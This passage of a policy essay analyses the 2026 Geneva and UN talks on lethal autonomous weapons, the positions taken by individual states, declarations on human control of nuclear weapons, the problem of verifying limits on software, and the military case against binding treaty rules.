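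Russia did the most to weaken the mandate. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and on the last night it reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates told Løvold that the Russian ambassador claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia also argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. American and Russian diplomats had already rewritten the experts' elements together in September. According to the Washington Post investigation that Yu summarises, they removed a requirement that a person review AI-selected targets before an attack, and a phrase about weapons being "predictable and reliable". The review requirement resembled provisions in the Pentagon's own directive, which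 suggests that American officials objected less to the practice than to an international obligation to follow it.

Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Pakistan told delegates that the decision would determine whether the convention was credible.

China has kept its position vague. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that nobody can stop after launch. When a UN committee voted on 29 October 2026 to urge the CCW to start negotiations, China abstained. The resolution passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. Four nuclear-armed states (Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and Belarus voted against it.

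South Korea voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but in Geneva that same year it joined the United States, Britain, Japan and others in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. It has mostly sided with its ally, the United States, in the Geneva talks, which fits South Korea's plans to find and strike launchers quickly.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate. Both views have some merit. The group will now write a text, whereas before it could only collect elements for one, but nobody has agreed what the text will prohibit. Løvold concludes that governments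 serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW.

Even a good treaty from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons might do little to prevent nuclear escalation, because humanitarian law is meant to protect civilians from indiscriminate attacks and excessive harm. An early-warning radar is a military target, and an autonomous weapon that destroyed one with no civilians nearby would probably break none of the rules under discussion. Limits on area, duration and target type would help to prevent such an attack, but only if the commander who set them knew that the radar was used to detect nuclear attacks.

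### Declarations and votes

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It calls for endorsing states to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is voluntary, and no one checks whether states follow it.

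The first draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, in almost the same words that the United States, Britain and France had used in 2022. The final text of November 2023 left out that promise, which was the sentence most directly relevant to nuclear war. This allowed more countries to sign what remained, a document about military AI in general.

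The UN General Assembly took up that subject in late 2025, in Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. It called for people to keep control and oversight of such systems and for nuclear-armed states to publish their policies on this. Nearly 120 states supported it, about 40 abstained and fewer than ten voted against, among them the United States and Russia. The United States had already promised human control in a statement of its own, and Russia has done so since. As with the elements in Geneva, both seem readier to state the principle themselves than to accept it from others. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so this one, like the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, can make a later reversal more embarrassing but cannot prevent it.

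### Why a promise about software is hard to check

Limits on autonomy would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count warheads on missiles. Missiles are large, and building more of them takes factories and years. But a software update can, within minutes, allow a drone to attack without an operator's approval, and the drone looks the same afterward. An inspector who watched an operator approve every test attack would learn only how the drone behaved that day. Even access to the software would not be enough, because a state could show one version and keep another elsewhere.

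One partial solution is for states to record the sensor data and the operator's commands for every attack, as Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013. The state would keep the record secret but deposit a short code calculated from it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If another country alleged that a machine had attacked by itself, the state could produce the record and use the code to show that it was unchanged. This would help an honest government clear its name after an incident, but it would not expose a government that left its most autonomous weapons out of the system. The record also could not show whether the operator had examined the target or simply pressed the button.

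Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. Each navy can see whether a drone crossed the 10-kilometre line or broadcast its code, just as in 1972 each could see where the other's guns were pointing. Each can also see how quickly a swarm counter-attacks. If it fires two seconds after it comes under attack, no person approved that decision.

A navy could evade a rule requiring human approval before firing by programming its swarm to wait a minute, so that the reply looked human. The delay would still slow the exchange and give officers on both sides time to stop their forces. Much of the rule's benefit would therefore remain, though not the human judgement it requires. Agreements between rivals are thus more likely to last if they limit what machines do near each other and leave aside who or what makes the decision.

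### The military case against binding limits

Armed forces have good reasons to resist some of these measures. A ship's crew with 40 seconds to stop a missile cannot approve each shot, so strictly requiring human approval would lead to deaths without preventing any. Most treaty proposals allow for such defences, but officers fear that a loosely worded ban could still cover them. Autonomy also matters most to the side with fewer soldiers and worse communications. If Ukraine had to keep a working radio link to every drone, Russia's jammers would immediately become more effective.

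The United States adds that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians if armed forces use them properly. This is plausible for a weapon that guides itself more accurately to a target someone has checked, but it is a less convincing reason to delete a requirement to check. The United States also argues that a voluntary text is quicker to adopt and easier to revise as the technology changes. This is a fair point, since a treaty's definition of a term such as "autonomous" might be out of date before enough parliaments had ratified it.

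The most serious objection is that a protocol's limits would bind only the states that join and obey it, and a member that cheats would be hard to catch. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined, because they feared a Russian attack. Finland's neighbours would probably treat a ban on autonomous drones the same way if Russia had thousands of them.

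Binding rules have worked better for weapons that armies could do without. Lasers designed to blind people would have added little to what rifles and artillery already do, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned them in 1995, before anyone had used them in war. By May 2026, the ban had 111 member states, including the United States, Russia and China.

Fast drones are so useful that the states that matter most for nuclear escalation are unlikely to accept a general ban on them. Armed forces would give up less under a narrower rule. A navy that promised to keep its autonomous weapons away from warning satellites, and not to let them counter-attack a crewed ship automatically, could still defend itself against every incoming missile. It would strike back perhaps a minute later, a delay that matters little over long distances.
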